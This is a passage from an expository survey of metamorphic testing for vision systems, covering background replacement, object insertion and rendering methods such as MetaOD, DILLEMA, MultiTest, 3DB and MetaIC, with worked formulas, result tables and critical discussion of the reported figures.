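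An earlier version of the work did use real scenes. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, had 38 alterations, most of which placed the object in a new background photograph, either directly or with its edges blended in. Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, they computed a score for how far an answer depends on the object. For an image with the object removed, the score is

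[max(0, p − p′) / p] × max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)

where the correct label has probability p and rank j before the removal, and p′ and j′ after it. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the label falls from first place to fourth, the score is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A label that stays in first place scores zero, however much its probability has fallen. On this point the older score is much stricter than the later relation, which would let the same answer pass.

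### How often people confirmed the violations

Tian and colleagues measured precision on three single-label classifiers trained on ImageNet and one multi-label classifier, TResNet-XL, trained on COCO, whose images show everyday scenes with several objects. They tested only answers that were correct on the source image. Two graduate students then inspected a random sample of the violations, which took each of them about 15 hours. To estimate how common violations are, Tian and colleagues ran the test on 18 single-label and three multi-label models.

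| | Object covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, single-label | 64.1% | 96.4% |
| Precision, multi-label | 78.2% | 86.5% |
| Share of correct answers in violation, single-label | 0.6% to 2.0% | 8.8% to 18.8% |
| Share of correct answers in violation, multi-label | 4.7% to 5.5% | 24.4% to 34.9% |

One confirmed violation was a photograph of a goldfinch that ResNet101 still labelled "goldfinch" after the bird had disappeared under a plain rectangle.

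Precision is lower when the object is covered because the test depends on knowing where every object of that kind is. In the single-label sample, the students did not confirm 235 violations of the object-corrupting relation, and in 181 of these the picture contained more than one object of the same kind. For example, ImageNet marks only one item in a picture labelled "confectionery" that contains several. After the software covers that item, the others are still visible, so the label is still right. In 32 cases, including four of those 181, the marked box was too small, as with a drilling platform whose upper half was outside the box. Extra objects are not a problem when the background is covered, since one visible object is enough to justify the label. The few false positives there came mostly from boxes that cut off part of the object, such as one that left out the tyre of a car wheel.

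The students checked whether the object was completely hidden, or completely preserved, in the altered image. They didn't directly judge whether an answer had relied on the background. A confirmed violation therefore means that the software made the altered image properly and the classifier got it wrong. Tian and colleagues go further and call the answer for the source image an "unreliable inference", meaning that the classifier based it mainly on the background. That doesn't always follow, since a classifier may fail on a small object surrounded by flat grey only because the image is unlike almost anything in the training data.

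The multi-label figures are high partly because the test is stricter. If a street scene has five labels and the classifier loses one of them when the background turns white, the whole answer counts as a violation, even though the other four labels are still right.

### Small objects and measured accuracy

The violations are spread across many images rather than concentrated in a few defective ones. Of the images on which at least one of the 18 single-label models violated the object-preserving relation, 31.8% produced a violation in exactly one model, and fewer than 2.7% did so in all 18. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the violations come more from the models than from the images.

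They found that violations are more common when the object is small. Many of the images on which most models failed showed balls, which are tiny compared with the players and sports equipment. They suspect that a classifier relies on the surroundings when the object gives it little information, and they advise caution when the object fills less than 30% of the picture. Their explanation is plausible, but the test is also harsher on images with small objects because it replaces more of the picture. When a ball fills 5% of the picture, the test replaces the other 95%.

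Models also misclassify images that violate the relations more often than other images. For this comparison, Tian and colleagues included images that the models had misclassified from the start. NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the 18 models, correctly classified 82.7% of all images, but only 49.4% of those that violated the object-preserving relation, compared with 88.4% of the rest. Leaving out the images that violated this relation raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points for the single-label models and 22 points for the multi-label models. Leaving out images that violated the object-corrupting relation raised single-label accuracy by only 1.3 points.

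Tian and colleagues' advice to remove the violating images before comparing models is questionable. The removed images are harder than average, so accuracy would rise for any model, and a classifier in use can't skip pictures with small objects. Different models also fail on different images, so each model would be tested on a different, easier set. It's more useful to report the two accuracies side by side.

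When Tian and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the share of correct answers that broke the object-preserving relation fell sharply at first, then levelled off along with accuracy. Among the 18 finished models, the more accurate ones violated this relation less often (a correlation of −0.90). For the object-corrupting relation the correlation was +0.70, so the more accurate classifiers were somewhat more likely to keep naming an object that was no longer visible. NASNetLarge did this most often, on 2.0% of its correct answers, or about 1.3% after allowing for false positives.

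### Choosing backgrounds that could occur

Plain-colour backgrounds show whether a classifier can work without the original background, but not how it would behave in a different place, which its owner usually wants to know. *DeepBackground*, a method for testing image recognition systems (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), measures background relevance, the degree to which the region outside the target object influences the system's answer. It combines this measure with a series of metamorphic relations, which it uses to generate follow-up images. It then reports inconsistent answers and uses background relevance to assess how robust the system is to background changes. A graded measure is useful because a system can depend heavily on the background without changing its top label. Zhang and colleagues found inconsistencies in tests of three commercial recognition services, which researchers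 test less often than research networks, and six convolutional networks.

Choosing real background scenes is harder than choosing rotation angles. A tester can try 5 degrees, then 10, and see where the failures begin, but scenes such as a desert, a kitchen and a harbour have no natural order. If the tester picks scenes at random, most will be absurd settings for the object, and a second random selection may give a different impression of the same model.

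Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, supply an order by measuring how far each new scene is in meaning from the original photograph. They select the scenes by keyword. Scene-recognition software first lists what it finds in the original, apart from the object under test, and for some pictures the list is very short. In their main example it contains only "sky" and "tree". To get more variety, they extend the list with an ontology, which here means a network of keywords linked by how often they occur in the same picture. The strength of the link from keyword a to keyword b is

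confidence(a → b) = share of images containing both a and b ÷ share of images containing a

Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 400 contain sky, 100 contain sea and 80 contain both. The link from sky to sea is the share of sky images that also contain sea, which is 80/400, or 0.2. The link from sea to sky is 80/100, or 0.8. The direction matters because far more images contain sky than sea.

In the first version of the work (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2022), the example starts from "sky" and "tree", and the ontology adds "earth" with a confidence of 52.1%, "field road" with 50.8%, "botanical garden" with 40.3%, "vegetable garden" with 27% and "water" with 20.3%. A further round starts from these new keywords and reaches "rock", "corn field" and even "florist shop". Each round moves further from the original scene, but it adds only things that people photograph together with those from the round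 before.

For each of 32 keywords, the software then looks for a scene in a collection of 20,000 background photographs. It takes the first one that gives a sufficiently realistic result when combined with the object. If m is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, x the source image and b the new scene, the follow-up image is

y = m·x + (1 − m)·b

with some blending along the edge. The new scene must not contain another object of the same kind. Liao and colleagues point out that if the test pastes a fish into a scene that already has fish in it, the label "fish" shows nothing about the pasted one, and erasing the other fish would leave holes. Liao and Chen decided against a generative model for a related reason. When they asked one for a sea, it sometimes added fish, and when they asked for a flower, it sometimes added an insect. Both were among the nine classes that their classifiers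 had learned to recognise.

A separate group of networks then measures the distance d between each follow-up image and the original. For every pair of follow-up images j and k, the software plots a point at (d_j, d_k), coloured by how much the classifier's responses to the two images differ. It makes one such plot for the classifier's confidence and three for the activity of neurons near the end of the network. A classifier that fails only when the new scene is far from the original has small differences near the origin and larger ones further out. Three machine learning practitioners used the plots to judge whether each of 250 small classifiers was invariant, borderline or not invariant.

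A single score can miss important differences between classifiers. Liao and Chen present four classifiers with the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy, but practitioners passed one, called one borderline and failed two. One of the failed models assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, and its most relevant neurons responded inconsistently, which suggests that it relied on the background.

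### Diversity against consistency

A good set of backgrounds should be varied and should lead different practitioners to the same verdict. Liao and Chen found that these aims conflict. They measured variety by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the practitioners agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

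| How the backgrounds were chosen | Diversity | Consistency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.681 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| The most similar scenes | 0.133 | 0.906 | 0.232 |
| One scene from each band of distance | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.591 |
| Keywords chosen by the model CLIP | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Keywords from the ontology | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.650 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either figure is low. Using only the most similar scenes gives near-unanimous verdicts, but the test then covers very little. Choosing scenes with the ontology gives much more agreement than choosing at random, with only slightly less diversity. The ontology scores only a little higher than CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so a tester who already has CLIP may not find an ontology worth building.

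The consistency column, which Liao and Chen call "precision", measures whether three people read a plot in the same way, not the share of violations that contain a real error. The three could agree and all be wrong. Neuron coverage is also an indirect measure, since an image can activate new neurons just by being strange. The experiment shows that the method produces stable verdicts on varied scenes, but not that a classifier that passes will make fewer mistakes in use.

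A simple program can also replace the practitioners, though imperfectly. When trained on their verdicts, it agreed with the majority about 80% of the time on models left out of its training. Liao and colleagues found that worst-case accuracy alone matched those verdicts 64.4% of the time, so the plots add information.

Newer collections let testers skip much of this work. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and place them on real scenes, textures, plain black or white backgrounds, and random noise. The collection has 434,121 images, according to a supplement by Piekarek (2025), which also describes five quality grades from bad to very good. The grades let a tester discard badly made images before counting violations. *ObjectCompose*, by Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2025), tests current vision models on changed combinations of object and background.

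### Rewriting the scene in words

Cutting and pasting leaves the lighting and shadows of the old scene on the object. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, avoid this by generating the whole picture again from an edited description. Their method works like this:

1. A captioning model, BLIP2, describes the source image in several sentences.
2. A language model, LLaMA-2, receives the caption and the task, and lists the details that could change without changing the correct label.
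3. The language model suggests alternatives for those details, such as "snowy" for "foggy".
4. It rewrites the caption with some of the alternatives and adjusts the rest to fit. Simply replacing "tundra" with "desert" in a caption about snow would describe a snow-covered desert.
5. ControlNet, a diffusion model (a network that makes pictures by gradually removing noise), generates a new image from the rewritten caption. It also receives the outlines from the source image, so that objects stay where they were.

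The output relation requires the label to stay the same when the background changes. Baresi and colleagues took 25 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made five versions of each image, 125,000 in all. They tested three classifiers of increasing size.

| Classifier | Errors on the original images | Errors on the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.3% | 53.3% |
| ResNet50 | 2.6% | 45.5% |
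| ResNet152 | 1.5% | 42.3% |

On average the error rate rose from 3.1% to 47.0%, about 15 times as high. But the starting figures are suspiciously low. Tian and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy for ResNet50 on ImageNet's validation images, an error rate of about 25%. From a starting rate of 25%, a rise to 47.0% would not quite double the errors. Baresi and colleagues may have taken their source images from data on which the classifiers had trained, which could explain the low figures. They also retrained ResNet18 on a mixture of original and generated images and report a 20% improvement on the original test set, which is hard to reconcile with a starting error rate of only 5%.

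A language model can misjudge which details are safe to change, and an image generator can leave things out or invent them. Baresi and colleagues showed finished images to paid workers, five per image, and asked whether the label still applied. They didn't measure these hallucinations separately at each step. In a random sample of 300 images, the workers rejected one, so 99.7% were valid. Among 100 images that ResNet18 had misclassified, 82.7% were valid. The invalid shares, 0.3% and 17.3%, are the nearest thing to a hallucination rate for the whole process.

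The two rates are inconsistent. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the generated images. If 17.3% of those misclassified images were invalid, then at least 9% of all generated images were invalid, and the random sample should have contained about 28 invalid images instead of one. Baresi and colleagues make the safer choice and use the 17.3% rate to correct their results, which lowers the average error rate from 47.0% to 38.9%.

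DILLEMA also changes more than the background. In one example, the caption "A yellow bird on a twig" becomes "A blue bird on a twig", and the expected label, "bird", still applies. But many ImageNet labels are much narrower. A goldfinch recoloured blue is no longer clearly a goldfinch, so it may be reasonable for a classifier to label it as another species. Even when the new caption describes the same object, the generator redraws it from its outlines. An error on a DILLEMA image could therefore come from the new setting, the redrawn object or the picture's artificial look. Tian and colleagues' flat grey background is ugly, but it leaves every pixel of the object unchanged.

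### When the background is evidence

Background often carries information about the object, though all these methods treat dependence on it as a weakness, at least to some degree. A small grey lump is probably a mouse if it is beside a keyboard and a pebble if it is on a beach. Liao and Chen cite a 2004 psychology experiment by Davenport and Potter, which found that people also recognise objects better in settings where they belong. A classifier that ignored the setting completely would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

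Bayes' rule shows how much the setting should count. Suppose the choice is between a mouse and a pebble, and that the setting doesn't change what either of them looks like. Then

final odds = odds given the setting alone × how many times better the object's pixels fit a mouse than a pebble

The more likely object can depend on the background. In an invented example, the odds might be 50 to 1 in favour of a mouse on a desk and 500 to 1 in favour of a pebble on a beach.

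| | Blurred object, fits a mouse 2 times better | Clear object, fits a mouse 10,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| On a desk | Mouse, 100 to 1 | Mouse, 500,000 to 1 |
| On a beach | Pebble, 250 to 1 | Mouse, 20 to 1 |

When the background changes, a classifier that reasons perfectly keeps its answer if the object is clear and changes it if the object is blurred. Suppose a tester cuts out a blurred mouse and pastes it onto a beach. The answer "pebble" is wrong, as the tester knows, but it's the best answer available from the picture. A classifier trained to keep its answer in such cases would have to ignore the beach, and would then mislabel real pebbles.

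So the object-preserving relation is fair only when the object is recognisable by itself. The rise in violations for small objects is consistent with this, since a classifier shown a ball a few pixels wide has little to go on except the background. A tester could show people the cut-out object alone and keep only the images whose object they can name. Tian and colleagues' students checked that the object was still there, which is a weaker condition.

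The objection applies less to the object-corrupting relation, because that relation allows for background evidence. A single-label classifier has to give some label to a desk with a black rectangle next to the keyboard, and "mouse" is a sensible guess. That guess satisfies the relation as long as the classifier becomes less certain. The relation fails only for atypical objects, such as a mouse shaped like a toy car. The shape counts against the right label, so covering the mouse can properly make the classifier more certain. The better classifiers' slight tendency to keep naming hidden objects may therefore reflect good use of context as much as a flaw.

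However, a classifier learns how likely each object is in each setting from its training photographs, and those odds may not hold where it is used. Snow is evidence for wolves in a collection where most wolves stand in snow, but not at a zoo in summer. Background can also be a distraction. Tian and colleagues cite 2010 work by Qin and others in which removing the background from street scenes improved recognition.

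Ordering backgrounds by semantic distance allows a compromise between these positions. If the new scene is close to the old one, the odds of each label given the setting should hardly change. Moving a mouse from one desk to another gives a classifier no good reason to change its label, even if the mouse is blurred, so a violation there counts against the classifier. If the new scene is a coral reef, a changed label may be reasonable and is much weaker evidence of a fault. Liao and Chen want whoever judges a model to consider how likely each scene is, rather than demand invariance everywhere, and their plots make this possible by showing near and distant scenes separately.

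A tester could turn this into a rule by requiring the same label for every background within some distance δ of the original, just as a rotation test requires the same label within some angle. Choosing δ would take the same sort of judgement as choosing a rotation limit of 30 degrees. Liao and Chen don't set a δ and leave the decision to people looking at plots.

Distance in meaning is only a rough guide to what a scene implies about an object. A lake and a sea look alike and share many keywords, but a tiger shark belongs only in the sea. The links in the ontology also come from collections of photographs, which may have the same gaps as the classifier's training data. If the collections contain no photographs of wolves on lawns, the ontology will place lawns far from wolves, and the test won't count a misclassified wolf on a lawn as a failure, although it should.

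Unlikely scenes can matter most. A cow on a motorway is rare, but a driver-assistance system that relies on the setting to rule it out is dangerous. The tester should require that system to label the cow correctly whatever the background, but can accept some mistakes from an app that sorts holiday pictures.

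## How can an object be added to a photograph in two or three dimensions?

Insertion adds one object to a photograph and, unlike background replacement, leaves the rest unchanged, apart perhaps from a shadow. The test is useful because the tester knows exactly what was added and where. If someone pastes a bird into an empty patch of sky above two elephants, a system that found both elephants before should still find both.

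Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built their insertion tool, MetaOD, for object detectors, not for classifiers or captioning systems. Shao (2021), in *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction*, did the same with a three-dimensional method for driving photographs. A detector returns a list, with a box, a label and a confidence score for every object it finds. This makes the output relation easy to write down. If d(i) is the list for the source image i, and i′ is the follow-up image with the object o pasted in, then

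d(i′) without the entry for o = d(i)

Leaving o out of the comparison is a cautious choice, because a detector may miss a pasted object due to its hard edge or wrong lighting. Missing an elephant whose pixels haven't changed is much harder to justify.

### Cutting out, choosing and placing an object

MetaOD first collects objects to insert. It runs YOLACT, a network that marks which pixels belong to each object, on a large set of photographs and cuts out each detected object. Wang and Su obtained 5,843 cut-outs in 79 categories from 1,000 photographs in the COCO collection. Many were tiny or showed only part of an object because another object blocked the rest. MetaOD therefore sorts the cut-outs in each category by size and discards the smallest 90%.

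Next, MetaOD picks a cut-out that suits the photograph. If the photograph contains three birds, MetaOD computes a hash of each one, a short string of bits that is similar for similar-looking pictures. It averages the three hashes and picks the bird cut-out whose hash differs from that average in the fewest bits. If the photograph also contains dogs, it picks a dog cut-out too. This method can match a bird's colour and texture, but not whether it is flying or sitting, because the hash is based on pixels and not meaning. MetaOD then resizes the cut-out to the average size of the objects of its kind in the photograph, without rotating or blurring it.

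The position of the inserted object affects how many errors are found. Wang and Su pasted a bird into 50 photographs, either at random or close to an existing object, but never on top of one. Across eight detectors and 14,850 images for each approach, random placement exposed 1,454 errors and placement near an object exposed 2,529. They suggest that a nearby object disturbs the region a detector uses to recognise its neighbour. MetaOD therefore inserts objects near existing ones, at ten positions for every object the detector found in the original photograph.

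When a position causes an error, MetaOD searches for others that do too. It moves the cut-out towards the centre of the group of objects in the picture. If the error disappears, it moves the cut-out halfway back and tries again. Wang and Su took this idea from delta debugging, a way of tracking down software bugs by repeatedly changing an input that makes a program fail.

Finally, MetaOD compares the two lists. Demanding identical boxes would be too strict, because a detector's boxes drift by a few pixels for no important reason. The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union:

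IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 together, so the IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 40 pixels, it is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. At a typical threshold of 0.5, only the boxes with the smaller offset count as a match. MetaOD uses these matches to compute mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors, treating the original list as the correct answer. It reports a violation if the score is below 100%.

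This check can miss extra detections, because the usual way of computing mAP doesn't penalize an extra box if its confidence is lower than that of every correct box with the same label. A detector that starts reporting a third elephant, but with low confidence, can therefore still score 100%.

### What MetaOD found

Wang and Su used 500 COCO photographs as backgrounds and tested four commercial services and four public models.

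| Detector | Images with an inserted object | Images that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 38,939 | 6,060 (15.6%) |
| Google AutoML Vision | 18,655 | 2,738 (14.7%) |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 20,453 | 2,494 (12.2%) |
| IBM Vision | 13,280 | 1,515 (11.4%) |
| SSD MobileNet | 24,796 | 3,460 (14.0%) |
| SSD Inception | 29,072 | 3,988 (13.7%) |
| RCNN ResNet | 70,754 | 7,442 (10.5%) |
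| RCNN Inception | 76,257 | 10,648 (14.0%) |
| Total | 292,206 | 38,345 (13.1%) |

Of the 38,345 images that caused errors, 28,959 came from the initial placements and 9,386 from moving the object afterwards. The number of images differs between detectors because a detector that finds more objects gets more insertions. The whole experiment cost about $540 in fees.

A detector can fail by missing an object or reporting one that isn't there, by giving an object the wrong label, or by drawing its box badly. Wang and Su inspected about 800 of the images and found only failures of the first kind. In one street scene, a detector no longer found a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD inserted another car. In other pictures, the moon and a frisbee also went undetected.

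MetaOD chooses positions that are likely to cause trouble, so the 13.1% isn't the rate at which an extra object causes a detector to make errors in ordinary use. Each detector was tested on an average of about 73 versions of every background, so many of the 38,345 errors are probably the same weakness counted repeatedly. Some may have little to do with the insertion. If a detector lists a distant car with a confidence just above its cut-off, almost any small change to the picture could push the car off the list. Making a trivial change to the same photographs, such as brightening one corner slightly, would show how often this happens. The detectors are also several generations old.

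Wang and Su also used the images to retrain SSD MobileNet on driving photographs. Training for longer on the original 900 photographs gave an mAP of 9.3. Adding 900 images that had caused errors raised it to 10.5, while adding 900 that MetaOD hadn't screened for errors lowered it to 8.6. The evaluation set had only 100 photographs, so the gain is tentative. Oddly, each altered image kept the labels of its background, so a newly inserted car wasn't labeled as a car. This could explain why the unscreened images lowered the mAP, but the images that caused errors had the same problem.

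### How far away is the pasted car?

MetaOD's rule for resizing ignores perspective. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance Z has a height in the picture of

h = f × H / Z

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If f is 1,000, a car 1.5 metres tall is 150 pixels high at 10 metres and 37.5 pixels high at 40 metres. A photograph with one car at each distance gives an average of about 94 pixels, which is right only for a car 16 metres away.

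The position of the wheels in the picture also depends on distance. If the road is flat and the camera looks straight ahead from a height C, a point on the road at distance Z appears below the horizon by

v = f × C / Z

Dividing one equation by the other removes both the focal length and the distance:

h / v = H / C

Once the tester has chosen where the wheels go, the car's size in the photograph is fixed. If the camera is 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres tall must be three quarters as high as the gap between its wheels and the horizon.

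| Distance | Wheels below the horizon | Correct height of the car | Real height that a 94-pixel car would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 pixels | 150 pixels | 0.94 m |
| 20 m | 100 pixels | 75 pixels | 1.9 m |
| 40 m | 50 pixels | 37.5 pixels | 3.8 m |

The same cut-out looks toy-sized in the foreground and as tall as a lorry further up the road. MetaOD doesn't detect where the road is, so it can also place a car in mid-air.

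To use this rule, the tester has to find the horizon. Shao's method estimates a vanishing point, the point in a picture where parallel lines seem to meet. A lane marking that runs away from the camera, X metres to one side, appears f × X / Z pixels to the side and f × C / Z pixels below the horizon. Both distances shrink to zero as Z grows, so all such markings converge on the same point, which is on the horizon if the road is flat. The vanishing point also gives the direction of the road, and so the way an inserted car should face. These assumptions fail on a hill or a bend, where the tester needs a better model of the ground.

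Shao reconstructs vehicles in three dimensions from real photographs and uses heuristics to add them to empty spaces in other photographs, such as a clear stretch of road. The aim is to make images look more natural than random pasting does, because a detector's failure on an implausible image may show little about its ability. Shao used 500 driving photographs from the Apollo dataset. The published abstract omits which detectors Shao tested, how many errors they made and whether people found the images realistic. The method is sensible, but the abstract gives no evidence that it works better than MetaOD.

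### Rendering the object into the scene

An inserted object must appear at the right angle as well as the right size. A car straight ahead shows its back, while one in the next lane also shows part of its side. Turning a flat cut-out can't reveal a side that was missing from the original photograph. *MultiTest* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses three-dimensional car models instead. It tests driving systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, so the inserted car must look realistic in both the camera image and the LiDAR data.

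MultiTest uses LiDAR measurements to find the road surface and picks a position and heading on it for the new car. It rejects any position where the car would collide with something. The graphics program Blender renders the car through a virtual camera with the same settings as the real one, and a network adjusts the car's colours to match the scene. The new car may cover things behind it but not things in front of it. If it hides more than 90% of an existing object, MultiTest no longer requires the system to find that object.

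With a better insertion, Gao and colleagues can use a stricter output relation than MetaOD's:

d(i′) = d(i) plus the inserted object

In tests that started from 200 scenes, a detector that uses only a camera missed 4 objects in MetaOD's images, 75 when MultiTest inserted cars at random valid positions, and 90 when MultiTest used a search to keep the insertions that caused the most serious errors. Rendering doesn't explain the whole difference, because MultiTest can add three cars to a scene where MetaOD adds one object, its cars can partly hide other objects, and the detector has to find the new cars too. The search raised the count only from 75 to 90, which suggests that it contributed much less than the rest of the method for this detector.

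*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful recent insertions. It uses 4,273 real driving scenes and puts a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car in the path of a moving vehicle. To place the object, it fits a plane to the LiDAR measurements within four metres of the object, so the method also works on sloping roads. It renders the object with a simple camera model, then distorts the result to match the real lens. It takes the colour of the light from the sky in the photograph and adds a soft shadow where the object touches the ground, but not the long shadow that direct sun would cast.

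To decide which parts of the object to hide, the software estimates the distance to whatever each pixel showed originally. A pixel of the object at distance d disappears if something in the scene is closer than

d − max(0.55 m, 0.045 × d)

For a pedestrian 20 metres away, the margin is 0.9 metres, so only things nearer than 19.1 metres can hide them. Without a margin, small errors in the estimated distances could make parts of a pedestrian disappear behind a wall that is actually farther away. The software also requires LiDAR evidence of a closer object, and at the end it checks that no pixel outside the inserted object and its shadow has changed.

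Theodoridis and colleagues tested models that plan a car's path from camera images, so their output relation is directional, meaning that the planned path should change when a pedestrian is in the way. An independent detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the front-camera images in which it was visible, so poor insertion is unlikely to explain why a model would miss it. Even in the most favourable case, a standing pedestrian whom the car would reach in two seconds, the best of the six models planned an unsafe path 62% of the time. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, 34.9% of one model's paths moved by less than five centimetres on average.

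A detector may accept an inserted object that another network treats as an artefact, so they also ran three of the models on 308 photographs with a real stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed reported to the model. None planned a safe path when the collision was a second away or less. At a second and a half, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although moderate braking would have been enough. Rendering alone therefore doesn't explain the weak reactions.

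Diffusion models offer another way to blend an object in. *R3D2* (2025) inserts three-dimensional models, including ones generated from text, into reconstructed driving scenes. It adds the object's shadow and can also draw the shadow of a nearby tree on the object. *MObI* (2025) paints an object into a three-dimensional box that the user specifies, guided by a reference picture. When MObI replaced objects with newly painted versions of themselves, a detector still located them accurately, and its boxes for the untouched objects stayed almost the same. MetaOD's relation therefore nearly held, but replacing a car with the same car is a much milder change than adding one. Testers using such a model should also check which pixels it changed outside the object, because the relation depends on the rest of the image staying the same.

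A tester moves an object by deleting it in one place and inserting it in another. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) translate, rotate and scale objects this way in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*. Their scenes are LiDAR measurements shared between several vehicles rather than photographs, so an inserted car must stand on the road and avoid collisions from every vehicle's point of view.

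### What a single-label classifier should do

A single-label classifier has no list from which the tester could remove the new object. If it labels a photograph "dog" and the tester adds a large cat, "cat" is also a correct answer. Requiring the label to stay the same would report a failure where there is none. The simplest repair is to accept either label:

f(i′) is f(i) or the class of o

This is easy to satisfy, since even a classifier that ignores the dog completely once a cat appears will pass. A third label isn't always wrong. If the dog is lying on a sofa and the answer changes from "dog" to "sofa", the new label describes something in the picture, although adding a cat was no reason to switch to it.

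The probabilities allow a closer equivalent of MetaOD's relation. The tester sets aside the probability of the inserted class and rescales the others so that they again sum to 1:

q(l) = p(l) / (1 − p(o)) for every label l other than o

The values of q should then stay about the same after the insertion. In this invented example, the cat label's probability comes proportionally from all the other labels in one case and mainly from the dog label in the other.

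| | Dog | Sofa | Cat | All others | q(dog) | q(sofa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the insertion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| After, relation holds | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| After, relation broken | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The top label is "cat" in both of the last two rows, so the simpler relation can't distinguish them. But a good classifier need not keep these proportions exactly. A cat makes an indoor scene more likely, which could reasonably raise the score for "sofa" a little, so the tester should allow some tolerance. In a list of narrow classes such as ImageNet's, the inserted cat may also match several labels, and the tester has to exclude all of them.

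Classifiers that give several labels are easier to test because the new labels should be the old ones plus the inserted object's class. MetaIC applies the same idea to captions.

### Building the whole scene with 3DB

Another way to avoid the problem is to render the whole picture from scratch, with one object as its subject. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and a set of surroundings, then chooses what to vary, such as the object's orientation, its distance from the camera or the background. 3DB searches through the combinations, renders each scene, runs the classifier and shows on a dashboard where it failed. Because the user chose the object, the right label is known for every image, so a single image can expose a failure. Comparing pairs of images that differ in one respect shows what caused it.

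Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, on objects from 16 of its classes. Some of their findings confirm earlier work. The classifier classified a ball well from any side, but its accuracy on a drill depended heavily on the angle. Covering objects such as mugs and teapots with animal skin reduced accuracy by 90% to 95% on images it had got right, and its label usually matched the skin instead of the shape. These errors count as failures because the skin doesn't change what the object is, although such objects are unusual.

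Varying an object's size and the scene together exposed errors that separate tests would miss. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but not in one sunlit mountain scene.

Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug against 408 backgrounds. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains, where mugs are rare, and worst indoors and in cities, which complicates the idea that classifiers rely on familiar settings. They attribute this to clutter, and accuracy was indeed lower on backgrounds with more edges. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, because 3DB would count a label as an error even if it correctly named something else in a cluttered room. Some labels were plainly wrong, however, such as "traffic light" for a mug on a pavement with no traffic light in sight.

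The classifier was less accurate when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The label stayed the same for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and more water or milk shifted its answers towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". Its answers for this mug may have been unusually easy to change, because it recognised the mug only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a plain white background, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

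To test whether failures on rendered images also occur in real photographs, they built a digital copy of a studio room and chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then arranged the real objects in the real room, using a phone app to line up the view, and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Chance agreement would be 50%, since half the renderings were classified correctly, so the renderings were a good guide, at least for one network in one room. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, possibly because their surfaces are harder to reproduce, so it is worth confirming failures on shiny objects with a real photograph.

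## What should a caption gain or lose when an object is inserted, removed or moved?

MetaIC, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, pastes an object into a photograph much as MetaOD does, but it tests captions. If the caption names some elephants and the tester adds a bird, the new caption should name both. But a caption should mention only the objects that stand out, and nobody has defined how much an object must stand out to be included. A good caption may leave out a pasted object because it is too small, or leave out something else because the pasted object is very large.

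### Choosing a size and a place

MetaIC controls the new object's size and how much it covers to avoid both problems. YOLACT++, a later version of MetaOD's segmentation network, cuts the objects out of Flickr photographs, and the backgrounds come from COCO. Yu and colleagues used only 60 of COCO's 80 object classes because their software couldn't handle names of more than one word.

To set the size, MetaIC first works out a typical object area S for the background photograph. If the photograph has area s and contains objects with areas a₁, a₂ and so on, then

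S = Σ wᵢaᵢ, with weights wᵢ = exp(aᵢ/s) / Σ exp(aⱼ/s)

The area of the new object is then a random value between 0.8S and 1.3S. For example, if an image contains one object of 20,000 pixels, that object has a weight of 1, so S is 20,000 and the new object may cover between 16,000 and 26,000 pixels. To shrink a cut-out of 300 by 200 pixels to an area of 20,000, MetaIC multiplies its width and height by √(20,000/60,000), or about 0.58, which gives roughly 173 by 115.

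Larger objects get only slightly more weight, because the shares aᵢ/s all lie between 0 and 1 and their exponentials never differ much. With a second object of 60,000 pixels in the same image, S is about 41,300, just above the plain average of 40,000.

If the largest object fills 40% of the picture or more, the factors drop to 0.1 and 0.37 so that the new object still fits. Yu and colleagues chose all four factors from experience. The formula doesn't depend on what the objects are, so a spoon pasted next to a person can be bigger than the person, as in one of MetaIC's images.

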